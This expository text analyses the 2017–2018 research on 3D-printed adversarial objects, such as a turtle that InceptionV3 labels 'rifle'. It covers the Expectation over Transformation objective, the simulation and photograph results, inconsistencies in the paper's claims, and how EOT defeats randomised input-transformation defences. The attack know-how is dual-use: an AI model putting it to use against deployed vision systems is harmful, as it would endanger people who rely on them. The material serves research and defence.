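$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1,\ 0.75,\ -0.75) + (-0.4,\ 0,\ 0)\big] = (0.3,\ 0.375,\ -0.375)$$

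Brightening texel 1 raises the target's probability in pose 1 but lowers it in pose 2. Pose 1 has the stronger gradient, so the average brightens the texel, but by less than pose 1 alone would. With a step size of 0.1, the texture becomes $(0.23, 0.6375, 0.8625)$. To a first approximation, this step raises the target's log-probability by 0.086 in pose 1 and lowers it by 0.012 in pose 2, for an average gain of 0.037. If later steps make the target much less probable in pose 2, the logarithm will increase that pose's gradient until it counts for more in the average.

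A colour texture has three values per texel, and the same blending weights apply to each of them.

### The colour penalty and its weight

The objective for the solid objects is the one from the thousand flat images, with the rendering formula in place of the flat transformation:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid M_t x' + b_t) - \lambda \, \lVert \mathrm{LAB}(M_t x' + b_t) - \mathrm{LAB}(M_t x + b_t) \rVert_2\big]$$

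The original texture is $x$, the altered one is $x'$, and $M_t$ and $b_t$ belong to the sampled view $t$. After each step, the program clips every texel value to the range from 0 to 1.

As before, the penalty compares what an observer would see, here two renderings of the object in the same view, one with the original texture and one with the adversarial one. A patch that covers a large, exposed area of the shell affects many pixels, so it adds a lot to the penalty. Unused corners of the texture file add nothing, and neither does the background, which is the same in both renderings.

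A strict limit on the average visible difference would be much harder to enforce than the penalty, which only adds a term to the gradient. After each step, the program would have to find the nearest texture whose renderings stay within the limit on average over all poses.

LAB describes a colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. The penalty squares the differences in these values, sums them over all pixels and takes the square root, so it ignores the pattern the differences form. A difference of 1 unit in each of 10,000 pixels gives the same total, 100, as a difference of 100 units in a single pixel. The objective therefore allows bold marks in a few places as well as a faint change everywhere. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that some of their perturbations are noticeable, but judge that a person can still identify the original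 object in every case.

The weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between success and visibility. Suppose texture A has a mean log-probability of −0.05 and a mean colour distance of 8, while texture B has −0.40 and 3. With $\lambda = 0.01$, A scores −0.13 and B scores −0.43, so the program selects A, the more reliable but more visible texture. With $\lambda = 0.1$, A scores −0.85 and B scores −0.70, so it selects B. The scores are equal at $\lambda = 0.07$.

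Because no formula gives the right value of $\lambda$ in advance, Athalye and colleagues tried four preset values for each combination of shape and target and tested the resulting textures on 100 new random views. They report keeping the texture with the smallest $\lambda$ that still received the target label in more than 90% of those views. In the objective as printed, however, a smaller $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty and a more visible change, so the least visible texture that still works would be the one with the largest $\lambda$. "Smallest" is probably a slip, or their program may have defined the weight the other way round.

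### Forty views at a time

Each step of the optimisation averages over a batch of 40 views, four times as many as in Athalye's demonstration with the rotated cat. New poses take a lot of computation, so Athalye and colleagues reuse up to 80% of each batch in the next step and draw at least 8 new poses.

Carrying a view over requires no call to the renderer because $M$ and $b$ depend on the pose and not on the texture. The program can store them, apply them to the updated texture and run the classifier again. The old pose still gives a new gradient because the texture has changed. With maximum reuse, 1,000 steps would take 8,032 poses instead of 40,000.

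The disadvantage is that an unrepresentative batch affects several steps in a row, because consecutive batches share most of their views. If the program discards the oldest views first, each pose stays for five steps, which limits how closely the texture can adapt to it. Any given spot on a ball is also hidden in at least half of the views in a batch, so the gradient for that spot typically comes from fewer than 20 views.

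### Two hundred simulated objects

Before turning to the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues tested the method in software. They downloaded ten 3D models of things that have ImageNet labels: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. They drew 20 random target labels for each shape, computed a texture for each of the 200 combinations, and rendered each textured object in 100 new random views.

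In these renderings, the object could face any direction. The camera's distance varied from 2.5 to 3.0 in the renderer's units, the object could sit slightly off-centre, and the background was a random solid colour. The table shows the results alongside those for the thousand flat images, with standard deviations between examples in brackets.

| | Flat images | Simulated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, unaltered | 70.0% (36.4) | 68.8% (31.2) |
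| Correct label, altered | 0.9% (2.0) | 1.1% (3.1) |
| Target label, unaltered | 0.01% (0.3) | 0.01% (0.1) |
| Target label, altered (adversariality) | 96.4% (4.4) | 83.4% (21.7) |

The attack suppressed the correct label almost as completely for solid objects as for flat images, but it was less successful at producing the target label. In about 15.5% of the views of altered objects, the classifier gave neither the correct label nor the target.

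The standard deviation of 21.7 points is more informative than the mean. If every object had a true rate of 83%, the random choice of 100 views per object would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points. Most of the spread must therefore come from real differences between the objects, and Athalye and colleagues describe the distribution as having a long tail of low values. In the October 2017 version, which covers five shapes and 100 objects with a mean of 84.0%, the least successful object did not receive its target label in any of its 100 views. The least successful of the thousand flat images still received its target label in 80.1% of views.

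A random sample from that version shows how uneven the results were. Each row gives the classifier's probabilities in four random poses.

| Shape | Target | Correct label, unaltered object | Target label, altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Bittern | 1%, 32%, 12%, 0% | 97%, 91%, 98%, 97% |
| Orange | Power drill | 73%, 29%, 20%, 85% | 89%, 75%, 98%, 84% |
| Baseball | Green lizard | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 66%, 94%, 87%, 94% |
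| Baseball | Airedale | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 94%, 6%, 96%, 18% |
| Barrel | Guillotine | 96%, 99%, 96%, 97% | 10%, 95%, 91%, 4% |
| Turtle | Bouvier des Flandres (a dog breed) | 94%, 98%, 90%, 97% | 1%, 6%, 21%, 84% |

The two baseballs have the same shape but different targets, and one attack worked much more consistently than the other. The classifier gave the turtle its target label in only one of the four poses. In the other three, the texture still prevented the correct label, with the classifier giving "turtle" a probability of at most 1%.

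When labsix announced the turtle, they wrote that their process worked for arbitrary 3D models. It can run on any textured shape, because nothing in the calculation is specific to turtles, but the simulated results do not support the claim that it succeeds for every shape and target. Some of the 200 combinations must have missed the 90% threshold at all four values of $\lambda$, because the mean could hardly have been as low as 83.4% otherwise. A longer search might have brought some of them up to the threshold, since Athalye and colleagues describe their search as minimal.

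The classifier mislabelled nearly a third of the unaltered renderings, for a baseline accuracy of 68.8%. For example, it barely recognised the dog in the sample before anyone altered its texture, perhaps because the 3D model was crude or the poses were unusual. For such an object, a fall in accuracy is weak evidence of the attack's effect. The rate at which the classifier chose the target label is better evidence, because it gave that label to only about one in 10,000 views of the unaltered objects.

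Athalye and colleagues also report how much the colours changed, but these figures are hard to use. The final paper gives an average distance per pixel of 0.0059 for the solid objects and 0.000056 for the flat images, about a hundredfold difference. The October 2017 version gives 0.000065 for its solid objects, close to the flat figure. The flat figure is the same in both versions, although one describes it as a distance in red, green and blue values and the other in LAB values. Athalye and colleagues state that solid objects generally need larger texture changes than flat images do, which is plausible, but the hundredfold gap may reflect a change of units.

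The final paper is also inconsistent about lighting. Its text says lighting varied in this simulation, but its table of simulation settings lists only distance, shift, rotation and background. The October 2017 version has the same table and does not mention lighting in its account of the test. Either Athalye and colleagues added lighting for the larger test without updating the table, or the text is wrong. The 83.4% is therefore not clear evidence that the textures withstand changes in lighting.

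### Preparing a texture for the printer

A printed object's texture also has to remain adversarial despite changes introduced by the printer, the room light and the camera. Athalye and colleagues point out that specifying the true distribution of such photographs would require a perfect model of the physics. They instead optimised over an approximate distribution, with random draws for each of these effects. They also chose the targets for the turtle and the baseball at random. The settings for both objects are given below, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

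| Setting | Range | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 | How far away the photographer stands |
| Horizontal and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 | Object slightly off-centre in the frame |
| Rotation | any | Which side faces the camera |
| Background | solid colour, each channel 0.1 to 1.0 | Whatever lies behind the object |
| Lighten or darken, by adding | −0.15 to 0.15 | Stray light that lifts the dark areas, or its absence |
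| Lighten or darken, by multiplying | 0.5 to 2.0 | Strength of the light and the camera's exposure |
| Each colour channel, by adding | −0.15 to 0.15 | Colour cast from the printer |
| Each colour channel, by multiplying | 0.7 to 1.3 | Too much or too little of one colour in the print |
| Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | Noise from the camera's sensor |

Rotation is unlimited, but the distance changes the object's apparent size by only about 20%, so a photographer who steps back to twice the nearest distance is outside the range. The backgrounds vary in colour but never contain an edge, a pattern or another object. The texture therefore doesn't depend on one background colour, but it isn't optimized for a cluttered room.

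The program varies the lighting widely by multiplying colour values by a number drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2.0. A colour value of 0.6 can fall to 0.3 or rise to 1.2, which is beyond the brightest value a picture can hold. Two thirds of the draws brighten the object and one third darken it.

None of these colour changes complicates the gradient. Multiplying a rendering by $a$ and adding $c$ gives

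$$a(Mx + b) + c = (aM)x + (ab + c)$$

which has the same form as before, with a new matrix and a new constant. The noise only adds to the constant. The exception is a pixel that goes beyond the brightest or darkest legal value. If the program cuts it off there, a small change to the texel no longer affects it, and its gradient is zero.

### Errors in the printed colours

Athalye and colleagues used commercially available full-colour 3D printing, with technical and financial support from the firm ZVerse. They compared a printed model with the digital texture and with a copy made on an ordinary laser printer, and found significant errors in the 3D print's colours. The errors also varied from one print to the next.

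In an earlier attack, from 2016, Sharif and colleagues made printed spectacle frames that fooled a face-recognition system. They used a map of how their printer reproduced colours to favour the ones it could print well. Such a map can correct consistent errors, but it is less useful when two prints of the same file differ. Athalye and colleagues therefore treated the printer as one more random transformation.

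The ranges in the table allow large errors. Multiplying the three channels of a mid-grey texel, $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, by 1.3, 0.7 and 1.0 gives $(0.65, 0.35, 0.5)$, a dusty pink. During optimisation, each new view can have a different colour error, whereas a finished print has one set of errors, the same from every side. The attacker does not know in advance which errors the print will have, so EOT searches for a texture that would work on many possible prints.

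Widening the distribution in this way usually makes the perturbation more visible. Athalye and colleagues predict that a more accurate printer, or a finer model of the colours it can produce, would have let them use a smaller perturbation. Their model shifts every colour on the object in the same way, while a real printer may reproduce browns well but dull a saturated green.

### What the rendering leaves out

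Athalye and colleagues call their account of rendering and photography a crude approximation. The clearest example is its treatment of light, which can make the picture brighter or darker but doesn't give a lamp a position. A real lamp lights one side of the turtle more than the other, and a flipper casts a shadow on whatever lies below it. On a glossy surface, the lamp's reflection forms a white highlight that moves as the camera moves and covers the texture underneath.

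The formula $Mx + b$ could represent some of this. When the lamp and the pose are fixed, a shadow multiplies the affected rows of $M$ by a number below one, and a highlight adds a constant to $b$. The same method could therefore have worked with a renderer that computed these effects, using random lamp positions as well as random poses. More recent work includes shading in the optimisation. For example, *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) does so to compute textures that mislead programs that cheat at video games.

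Other effects do not fit the linear formula. Light that bounces off one part of the shell onto another picks up colour from both, so the result depends on the product of two texels. Cameras also apply a curve to brightness values. They adjust colour balance according to what is in the frame, so a change to the texture can alter pixels elsewhere in the image.

The texture must have enough margin that differences between renderings and photographs do not change the label, so the renderer does not have to reproduce a photograph exactly. Wide random variation in brightness and colour may provide this margin even against effects that nobody modelled, but this is not mathematically guaranteed. Athalye and colleagues did not report how often the turtle and the baseball received their target labels in simulation under the printing settings, so the strength the attack lost between the renderer and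 the camera cannot be calculated directly.

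## What the photographs of the turtle and the baseball showed

Athalye and colleagues photographed the printed turtle and baseball 100 times each, walking around the object and raising and lowering the camera. They then ran InceptionV3 on every photograph. ImageNet has five labels for kinds of turtle, and they counted any of the five as correct.

| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
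|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 (rifle) | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 (espresso) | 31 | 10 |

Athalye and colleagues also printed both objects with unaltered textures, and report that InceptionV3 labelled these correctly every time over "a large number of samples". This makes the errors easier to interpret than those in the simulation, where the classifier often mislabelled unaltered objects. Since InceptionV3 could recognise both printed objects in photographs, the adversarial textures must account for nearly all the errors in the table. The comparison is not exact, because they do not give the number of control photographs or their range of angles and lighting.

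### Two ways to count a success

The classifier labelled the turtle a "rifle" in 82% of its photographs and failed to recognise it as a turtle in 98%. It gave the baseball the intended wrong label in 59% and failed to recognise it as a baseball in 90%. Any wrong label is enough to make a program overlook an object, so the higher figures apply to that goal, while the lower figures apply to causing a specific error, such as a false report of a rifle.

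The lower figures are more surprising because the classifier almost never gives an unaltered object the label that the attacker chose at random. Unlike Kurakin and colleagues' tests with images printed on paper, the photographs also showed how often a solid object seen from many sides received a chosen wrong label.

A majority vote over recent frames, as Lu and colleagues proposed, would rarely have corrected these errors, because very few of the photographs received the correct label. If a program classified five photographs of the baseball and the results were independent, then at the measured rates at least three would be labelled "espresso" about 67% of the time, and at least three "baseball" less than 1% of the time. For the turtle, "rifle" would win such a majority about 96% of the time. Voting would therefore have produced the attacker's label more often than classifying a single photograph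 did. This effect would be weaker on a real drive, because neighbouring frames tend to share their errors.

### How precise the percentages are

Athalye and colleagues give no margins of error. A standard way to add one to a count is the Wilson interval. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent trials succeed, the interval for the underlying rate is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

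with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For the turtle, $\hat p = 0.82$ and $n = 100$, which gives $0.808 \pm 0.075$. The same calculation for all four counts gives:

| Result | Photographs out of 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Turtle labelled "rifle" | 82 | 73% to 88% |
| Turtle not recognised | 98 | 93% to 99% |
| Baseball labelled "espresso" | 59 | 49% to 68% |
| Baseball not recognised | 90 | 83% to 94% |

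The intervals for "rifle" and "espresso" do not overlap, so the turtle is unlikely to have done better just because of which photographs were taken. The reason could be the shape, the target label or the quality of the print, and two objects are too few to separate these. Athalye and colleagues write that both objects receive the target label from most viewpoints. This is true of their photographs, but the baseball's interval reaches just below one half.

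These intervals are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes random, independent draws from a definite set of views. In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues say they do not call the viewpoints random because they were neither generated numerically nor sampled from a defined distribution, so it is unclear what population of views the 82% describes. A person walking around an object probably photographs some sides more often than others, and two pictures taken a step apart provide less information than two taken from opposite sides. If the 100 photographs provided only as much information as 25 independent ones, the intervals would widen to 63–92% for the turtle and 40–76% for the baseball.

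The intervals also do not cover differences between prints. The printer's colour errors varied, so a second turtle made from the same file might fool the classifier more or less often, and taking more photographs of the first turtle would not measure that difference.

### "At every viewpoint"

Labsix wrote in its announcement that InceptionV3 classifies the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and that the baseball "classifies as an espresso at every angle". Taken literally, both statements are false, because 18 photographs of the turtle and 41 of the baseball did not receive the target label. Athalye and colleagues also used "at every viewpoint" in the caption to the paper's first figure and kept it in 2018, although it is inconsistent with their own table.

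The claim that the turtle was classified as a rifle from every viewpoint may come from a video. Athalye and colleagues ran every frame through the classifier and describe the result as consistently "rifle". But a video follows one continuous path around an object, and they don't say how many frames it had. No finite number of pictures could prove success at every viewpoint. Even if all 100 photographs of the turtle had been classified as "rifle", the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate would have extended down to 96%.

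labsix also claimed, more loosely, that their objects "reliably fool neural networks" however one looks at them. If any wrong label counts as fooling the network, the rates of 98% and 90% come much closer to supporting this, although the photographs tested only one network.

The announcement includes photographs of the objects against backgrounds that should have helped the classifier. As labsix put it, nobody would expect to see a rifle underwater or an espresso in a baseball mitt, but the classifier still got these pictures wrong. The paper adds three photographs of the turtle in very different lighting, all of which the classifier labelled "rifle". These examples make it unlikely that the attack depends on a plain background or one kind of light, but they were selected, so they do not give a success rate for such conditions. Athalye and colleagues print all 200 photographs from the main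 test with their outcomes, but do not break the counts down by angle, distance or lighting.

### What changed between the two versions

Athalye and colleagues submitted the October 2017 version to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Before the paper appeared at ICML in July 2018, they doubled the size of the simulation and revised several claims. They added no printed objects, and the photograph counts are the same in both versions.

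| | October 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes in simulation | 5 | 10 |
| Textured objects in simulation | 100 | 200 |
| Photographs of printed objects | 100 of each | The same 100 of each |
| Unaltered turtle, in the first caption | Correct 100% of the time | Correct nearly 100% of the time |
| Note that the viewpoints were not random | No | Yes |
| Final claim of the abstract | Adversarial examples are a practical concern for real-world systems | 3D adversarial objects exist in the physical world |

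The new abstract fits the evidence better. One turtle that the classifier usually labels "rifle" is enough to show that such objects exist. Showing that they are a practical concern would require testing a system that people use, under conditions an attacker would face, and neither version of the paper includes such a test.

Athalye and colleagues weakened one claim in the revision but strengthened another. In their 2017 list of contributions, they claimed to "definitively show that adversarial examples pose a real threat in the physical world", and they repeated this in the shorter workshop paper. By 2018 they claimed only to demonstrate the existence of robust adversarial examples and objects. In the 2017 introduction, they wrote that they had conclusively demonstrated "a concern in real-world systems", which they strengthened to "a practical concern" in 2018.

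The paper's conclusion replaces "shows" with "suggest" but extends the claim from image classifiers alone to "real world systems". Someone who reads only the abstract therefore gets a more modest account of the result than someone who reads the whole paper.

They also softened their account of the opposing view. In 2017 they wrote that earlier results suggested that adversarial examples had "no hope of applying to physical-world systems". In the final version, they wrote that those results suggested real systems may not be at risk from examples made with standard techniques. This is closer to what Lu and colleagues had argued.

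### What the photographs did not test

Athalye and colleagues classified all the photographs with the same copy of InceptionV3 they had used to compute the textures. The test therefore gives no evidence about how another classifier or an object detector would label the turtle, or whether an attacker without access to the model's gradients could make such an object.

Athalye and colleagues optimised the textures for a narrow range of distances and did not report the distances in the photographs. A camera across a room would record the turtle in far fewer pixels, possibly too few to preserve the pattern. They also used only solid-colour backgrounds in the optimisation. Without a success rate for photographs with real backgrounds, readers cannot tell how much a cluttered scene weakens the effect.

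On 8 November 2017, eight days after the announcement, a programmer created a repository for an entry on Athalye and colleagues' paper in the ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge. The challenge invited outsiders to repeat the experiments in papers submitted to the conference. The entry consists mainly of Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. Anyone can check the optimisation by rerunning code, but they would also need a colour 3D printer and a camera to check the photograph counts.

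In a Brown University student thesis, *An Exposition of Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks*, Shi (2018) set out to reproduce the results with flat pictures. He altered images of a cat, a chihuahua and a hot pot to be classified as "guacamole", "cockroach" and "pillow", then tested photographs of them taken from printouts and from a monitor. Such tests help assess whether flat images altered with EOT still fool a classifier when photographed, but they do not involve the hidden surfaces and changing outlines of a solid object. Shi also thanks Athalye for guiding him through the work, so the thesis is not a fully independent check. The counts of 82 and 59 still rest on the original team's photographs of one turtle and one baseball.

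### Revolvers, holsters and coffee

When the classifier did not assign the target label, it often assigned a related one. Athalye and colleagues report that the turtle's most common label after "rifle" was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". The classifier often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". ImageNet has no plain "coffee" label, so "coffee" here probably means "coffee mug" or "coffeepot".

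Because ImageNet lists "rifle" and "assault rifle" separately, some of the turtle's 16 other errors would count as successes for an attacker who wanted any gun label. Athalye and colleagues do not say how many photographs received each label, so the rate for all guns could be anywhere from just above 82% to 98%. Their wording also leaves some doubt about whether they counted these labels in the photographs or in simulated views.

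The structure of the classifier offers an explanation for the related labels. The last layer of InceptionV3 does not examine the picture afresh for each label. It calculates every score from the same list of features, $h$, which the earlier layers have extracted:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + c_k$$

Each label $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ and constant $c_k$. If two kinds of object look alike, their labels usually have similar weights, so a texture that raises one label's score tends to raise the other's.

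An invented example shows how this can produce a near miss. Suppose one feature responds to a metal barrel, another to a wooden stock and a third to a shell pattern, though real features rarely have such clear meanings. The adversarial texture raises the barrel feature by 2 and the stock feature by 1, and lowers the shell feature by 3. In another pose, the part of the texture that imitates the stock is hidden, so the stock feature does not change.

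| Label | Weights (barrel, stock, shell) | Original score | Score with full pattern | Score with stock hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | 2, 2, −1 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Revolver | 2.5, 0.5, −1 | 0 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Teapot | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Turtle | −1, 0, 3 | 8 | −3 | −3 |

When the full pattern is visible, "rifle" has the highest score. When the stock is hidden, the attack weakens and "revolver" scores highest, while "turtle" still scores far lower. The attack can therefore partly fail without the classifier returning to the correct label.

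The optimisation penalises this. The gradient of $\log P(\text{rifle})$ with respect to another label's score is minus that label's probability, so the strongest competitor's score gets the largest downward push. With the stock hidden, that competitor is "revolver", to which the softmax gives a probability of about 73%. But weakening the barrel feature to lower the "revolver" score also lowers the "rifle" score. The optimisation therefore has to find the few features that separate the two labels and make them visible from every side.

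"Holster" and "bakery" need a slightly different explanation, since a holster does not look much like a rifle, nor a bakery like a cup of espresso. Networks learn from whole photographs, in which holsters often contain guns and bakeries may serve coffee, so these labels may share features because the objects appear together. Athalye and colleagues call the labels semantically similar, which describes the pattern but does not explain it. They could have tested whether the pattern held across the 200 simulated objects by counting how often the runner-up label was related to the random target, but they report it only for the turtle and the baseball.

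### People who saw altered pictures for a fifteenth of a second

The near misses suggest that the turtle's texture contains features that InceptionV3 associates with guns. They do not show whether the human visual system would respond to those features too, and Athalye and colleagues did not report a test with human observers.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran such a test on flat pictures in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. One clue that led them to it was the cat picture that Athalye had altered in July 2017 to be labelled as a computer under many changes of view. They thought the altered cat had features that look computer-like to a person, but they could see no meaningful structure in a well-known perturbation made for a single view, even when it was magnified. They suspected that a perturbation contains real features of its target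 when it has to work on more models or from more viewpoints.

They computed perturbations to fool ten ImageNet classifiers at once. To make the classifiers' input more like a person's, they blurred each picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does. They grouped ImageNet's labels into six familiar categories, paired as dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage.

In the experiment, 38 people sat 61 cm from a screen and viewed four kinds of pictures. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, and then ten high-contrast random patterns covered it for 20 milliseconds each. Participants pressed one of two buttons to classify the picture, for example as "dog" or "cat". Such a brief view prevents perfect scores even on ordinary pictures, which makes small effects measurable. It also limits the brain's use of feedback between visual areas, feedback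 that the tested networks lack.

| Condition | Picture | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | An ordinary dog or cat | Normal accuracy at this speed |
| Adversarial | A dog altered towards "cat", or the reverse | Whether the perturbation causes errors |
| Flipped | The same, with the perturbation upside down | Whether any similar disturbance would do the same |
| False | Something else, such as an airplane, altered towards "dog" or "cat" | Whether the perturbation influences which wrong answer people choose |

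The perturbations changed each colour value by up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 40 in the false condition. People could see these changes, but with unlimited time they would usually still have named the original object.

Elsayed and colleagues first tested the pictures on two classifiers that they had not used to make them. These classifiers assigned the target category to between 57% and 89% of the adversarial pictures, depending on the classifier and the pair of categories, and to at most 1.5% of the flipped ones. The attack therefore transferred well between networks, and its success depended on how the perturbation lined up with the picture. However, both test classifiers were retrained versions of designs already in the group of ten, so they were not entirely unfamiliar.

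The clearest result for people comes from the false condition, in which neither button was correct. Participants chose the target category significantly more than 50% of the time for all three pairs, whereas a perturbation that only degraded the picture should have left the choice at 50%. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables, and it was significant among participants' faster answers but not among their slowest third.

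The perturbations also caused errors when the correct answer was available. Average accuracy was significantly lower on adversarial pictures than on clean ones. Flipped pictures are a more informative comparison than clean ones because they have nearly the same amount and kind of disturbance as the adversarial pictures. Across all trials, accuracy was lower on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones for pets and vegetables ($p < 0.001$), and the difference was borderline for spiders and snakes ($p = 0.05$).

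The difference is less clear when counted by participant. Accuracy was lower on adversarial than on flipped pictures for 22 of 35 participants shown pets, 16 of 24 shown spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 shown vegetables. If each participant had been equally likely to do better on either kind, a split as uneven as the one for vegetables would occur about 2% of the time, but splits like the other two would occur more than 15% of the time. This count ignores the size of each person's difference, so it is a weaker test than the one over all trials, but it does suggest that the effect was modest and that many participants did not show it.

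These results support the idea that perturbations that fool many networks contain features people also use, at least in the first moments of looking. This could help explain the turtle's near misses. Fine detail that matters only at exact pixel positions is of little use in a texture that has to work from all sides, so the optimisation may produce coarser patterns that resemble parts of a gun. Athalye and Sutskever's comparison with an ensemble suggests that averaging over views is closely related to averaging over models.

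Elsayed and colleagues did not test the turtle, the baseball or any other solid object, and they made their perturbations differently. These had to fool ten networks in one view, while the turtle's texture had to fool one network in many views, so some of its pattern may exploit quirks of InceptionV3 that neither people nor other networks share. The experiment also gave participants only two choices and a fifteenth of a second to look, so a small bias towards "cat" does not mean that anyone would mistake the turtle for a rifle. To find out whether the turtle's texture affects people, researchers could briefly show them photographs of the printed turtle and ask them to choose between "rifle" and another wrong answer, with a flipped version of the texture as a control.

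## Defences that transform the input at random

Slightly enlarging or rotating an ordinary adversarial image often stops it from fooling a classifier. In late 2017, several research groups tried to use this weakness as a defence. If a program randomly resizes, crops or pads every picture before classifying it, the attacker cannot know which version the network will receive. A perturbation computed for one version should then fail on most of the others.

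### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues added two steps before an ImageNet classifier. The first resizes a 299-by-299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side. The second places it at a random position in a 331-by-331-pixel frame and fills the rest with zeros. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, and the program draws a new one for every image. The network needs no retraining, and the steps take almost no time.

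They tested the defence on pictures that all their networks had classified correctly. With the random steps added, InceptionV3 still labelled 97.3% of the unaltered pictures correctly. They then considered three kinds of attacker. The first does not know about the random steps, the second computes the perturbation for a single fixed pattern of resizing and padding, and the third computes it for 21 fixed patterns at once. The table shows how often the defended InceptionV3 classified the pictures correctly under each attack.

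| Attack | Unaware of the defence | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, limit of 10 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search iteratively for a very small change that causes an error. Both reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%, but they had almost no effect on the defended one until the attacker used 21 patterns. Like the perturbations in Luo and colleagues' cropping tests, such small changes barely cross the boundary between two labels and are easy to undo. Even enlarging the picture from 330 to 331 pixels restored the correct label for 97.8% of the Carlini-Wagner images.

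In the last column, the Carlini-Wagner attack left InceptionV3 with an accuracy of 0.6% on the 21 patterns that the attacker had used, but 62.9% on random patterns. The perturbation had adapted to the fixed list, which is also the drawback of optimising over five preset zoom levels instead of random ones. Even so, attacking only 21 patterns had lowered the defence's accuracy by 34 percentage points, which should have been a warning. Xie and colleagues did not attack all 12,528 patterns because they considered this "computationally impossible" and thought that the attack might never converge.

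They also combined the defence with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, and entered it in a competition at NIPS 2017, a large machine-learning conference. The entry correctly classified 92.4% of the adversarial images from 156 attacks, compared with 77.3% for adversarial training alone. It came second among 107 teams, and the competition's report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), lists among its advantages that it needs little extra computation.

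### Crops, missing pixels and borrowed patches

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five ways of cleaning a picture before classification. Two are deterministic: reducing each colour value to 3 bits, and JPEG compression. The other three can involve chance:

- **Cropping.** The program takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224-by-224 picture, enlarges them and averages the network's predictions.
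- **Total variance minimisation.** It drops pixels at random, then computes a smooth picture that fits the remaining ones.
- **Quilting.** It rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5 patches of clean photographs, choosing each at random from the ten closest matches in a store of a million. The result contains no pixel that the attacker has touched.

They retrained a ResNet-50 network on pictures transformed in each of these ways and attacked the retrained networks. For comparison, they attacked a different network that had undergone adversarial training. The table gives each network's accuracy.

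| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimisation | Quilting | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| One step | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Repeated one-step | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The transformations look far better than adversarial training against the three repeated attacks, but the comparison favours them, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker knew the network's parameters but did not know that the input would be transformed first. The figures therefore measure how well the defence removes perturbations that were not designed to survive it.

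In their discussion, Guo and colleagues argued that randomness would force an informed attacker to find a perturbation that works for a whole distribution of pictures, which is harder than fooling the network on one picture. This is correct, but EOT solves that problem.

### The defence as one more distribution

To attack a randomised defence with EOT, the attacker averages over the defence's own random steps. Anyone attacking a published defence can run its code and sample from exactly the right distribution, whereas Athalye and colleagues could only approximate the distribution of photographs that a camera would take of the turtle. The distribution in Xie and colleagues' defence is also narrow, because the defence enlarges a picture by at most about 10%. This is well within the range of zooms that the thousand flat images altered with EOT had withstood.

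Nor does the attacker have to try all 12,528 patterns. Suppose that ten random patterns give these gradients for a single pixel:

$$5,\ -3,\ 2,\ -4,\ 6,\ -1,\ 3,\ -5,\ 4,\ 3$$

The ten gradients have a mean of 1, so brightening the pixel helps on average, but an attacker who sampled only one of them would have a 40% chance of darkening it instead. Their standard deviation is about 4. If the gradients over all patterns follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, the average of several draws behaves as follows.

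| Draws averaged | Typical error | Chance of moving the pixel the right way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 40 | 0.6 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 99% |

The total number of patterns does not appear in this calculation. Forty draws are about as informative about a billion patterns as about 12,528, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

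### Nine defences tested again

In July 2018, at the same conference as the turtle paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported attacks on nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker who can see the network and the defence. For the randomised defences, this attacker knows the distribution of the random steps but not the particular draw.

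"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" concluded that seven of the nine defences it examined relied on obfuscated gradients. Such a defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who can estimate the gradient another way can find them. The causes include randomness, a step with no usable derivative, and a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

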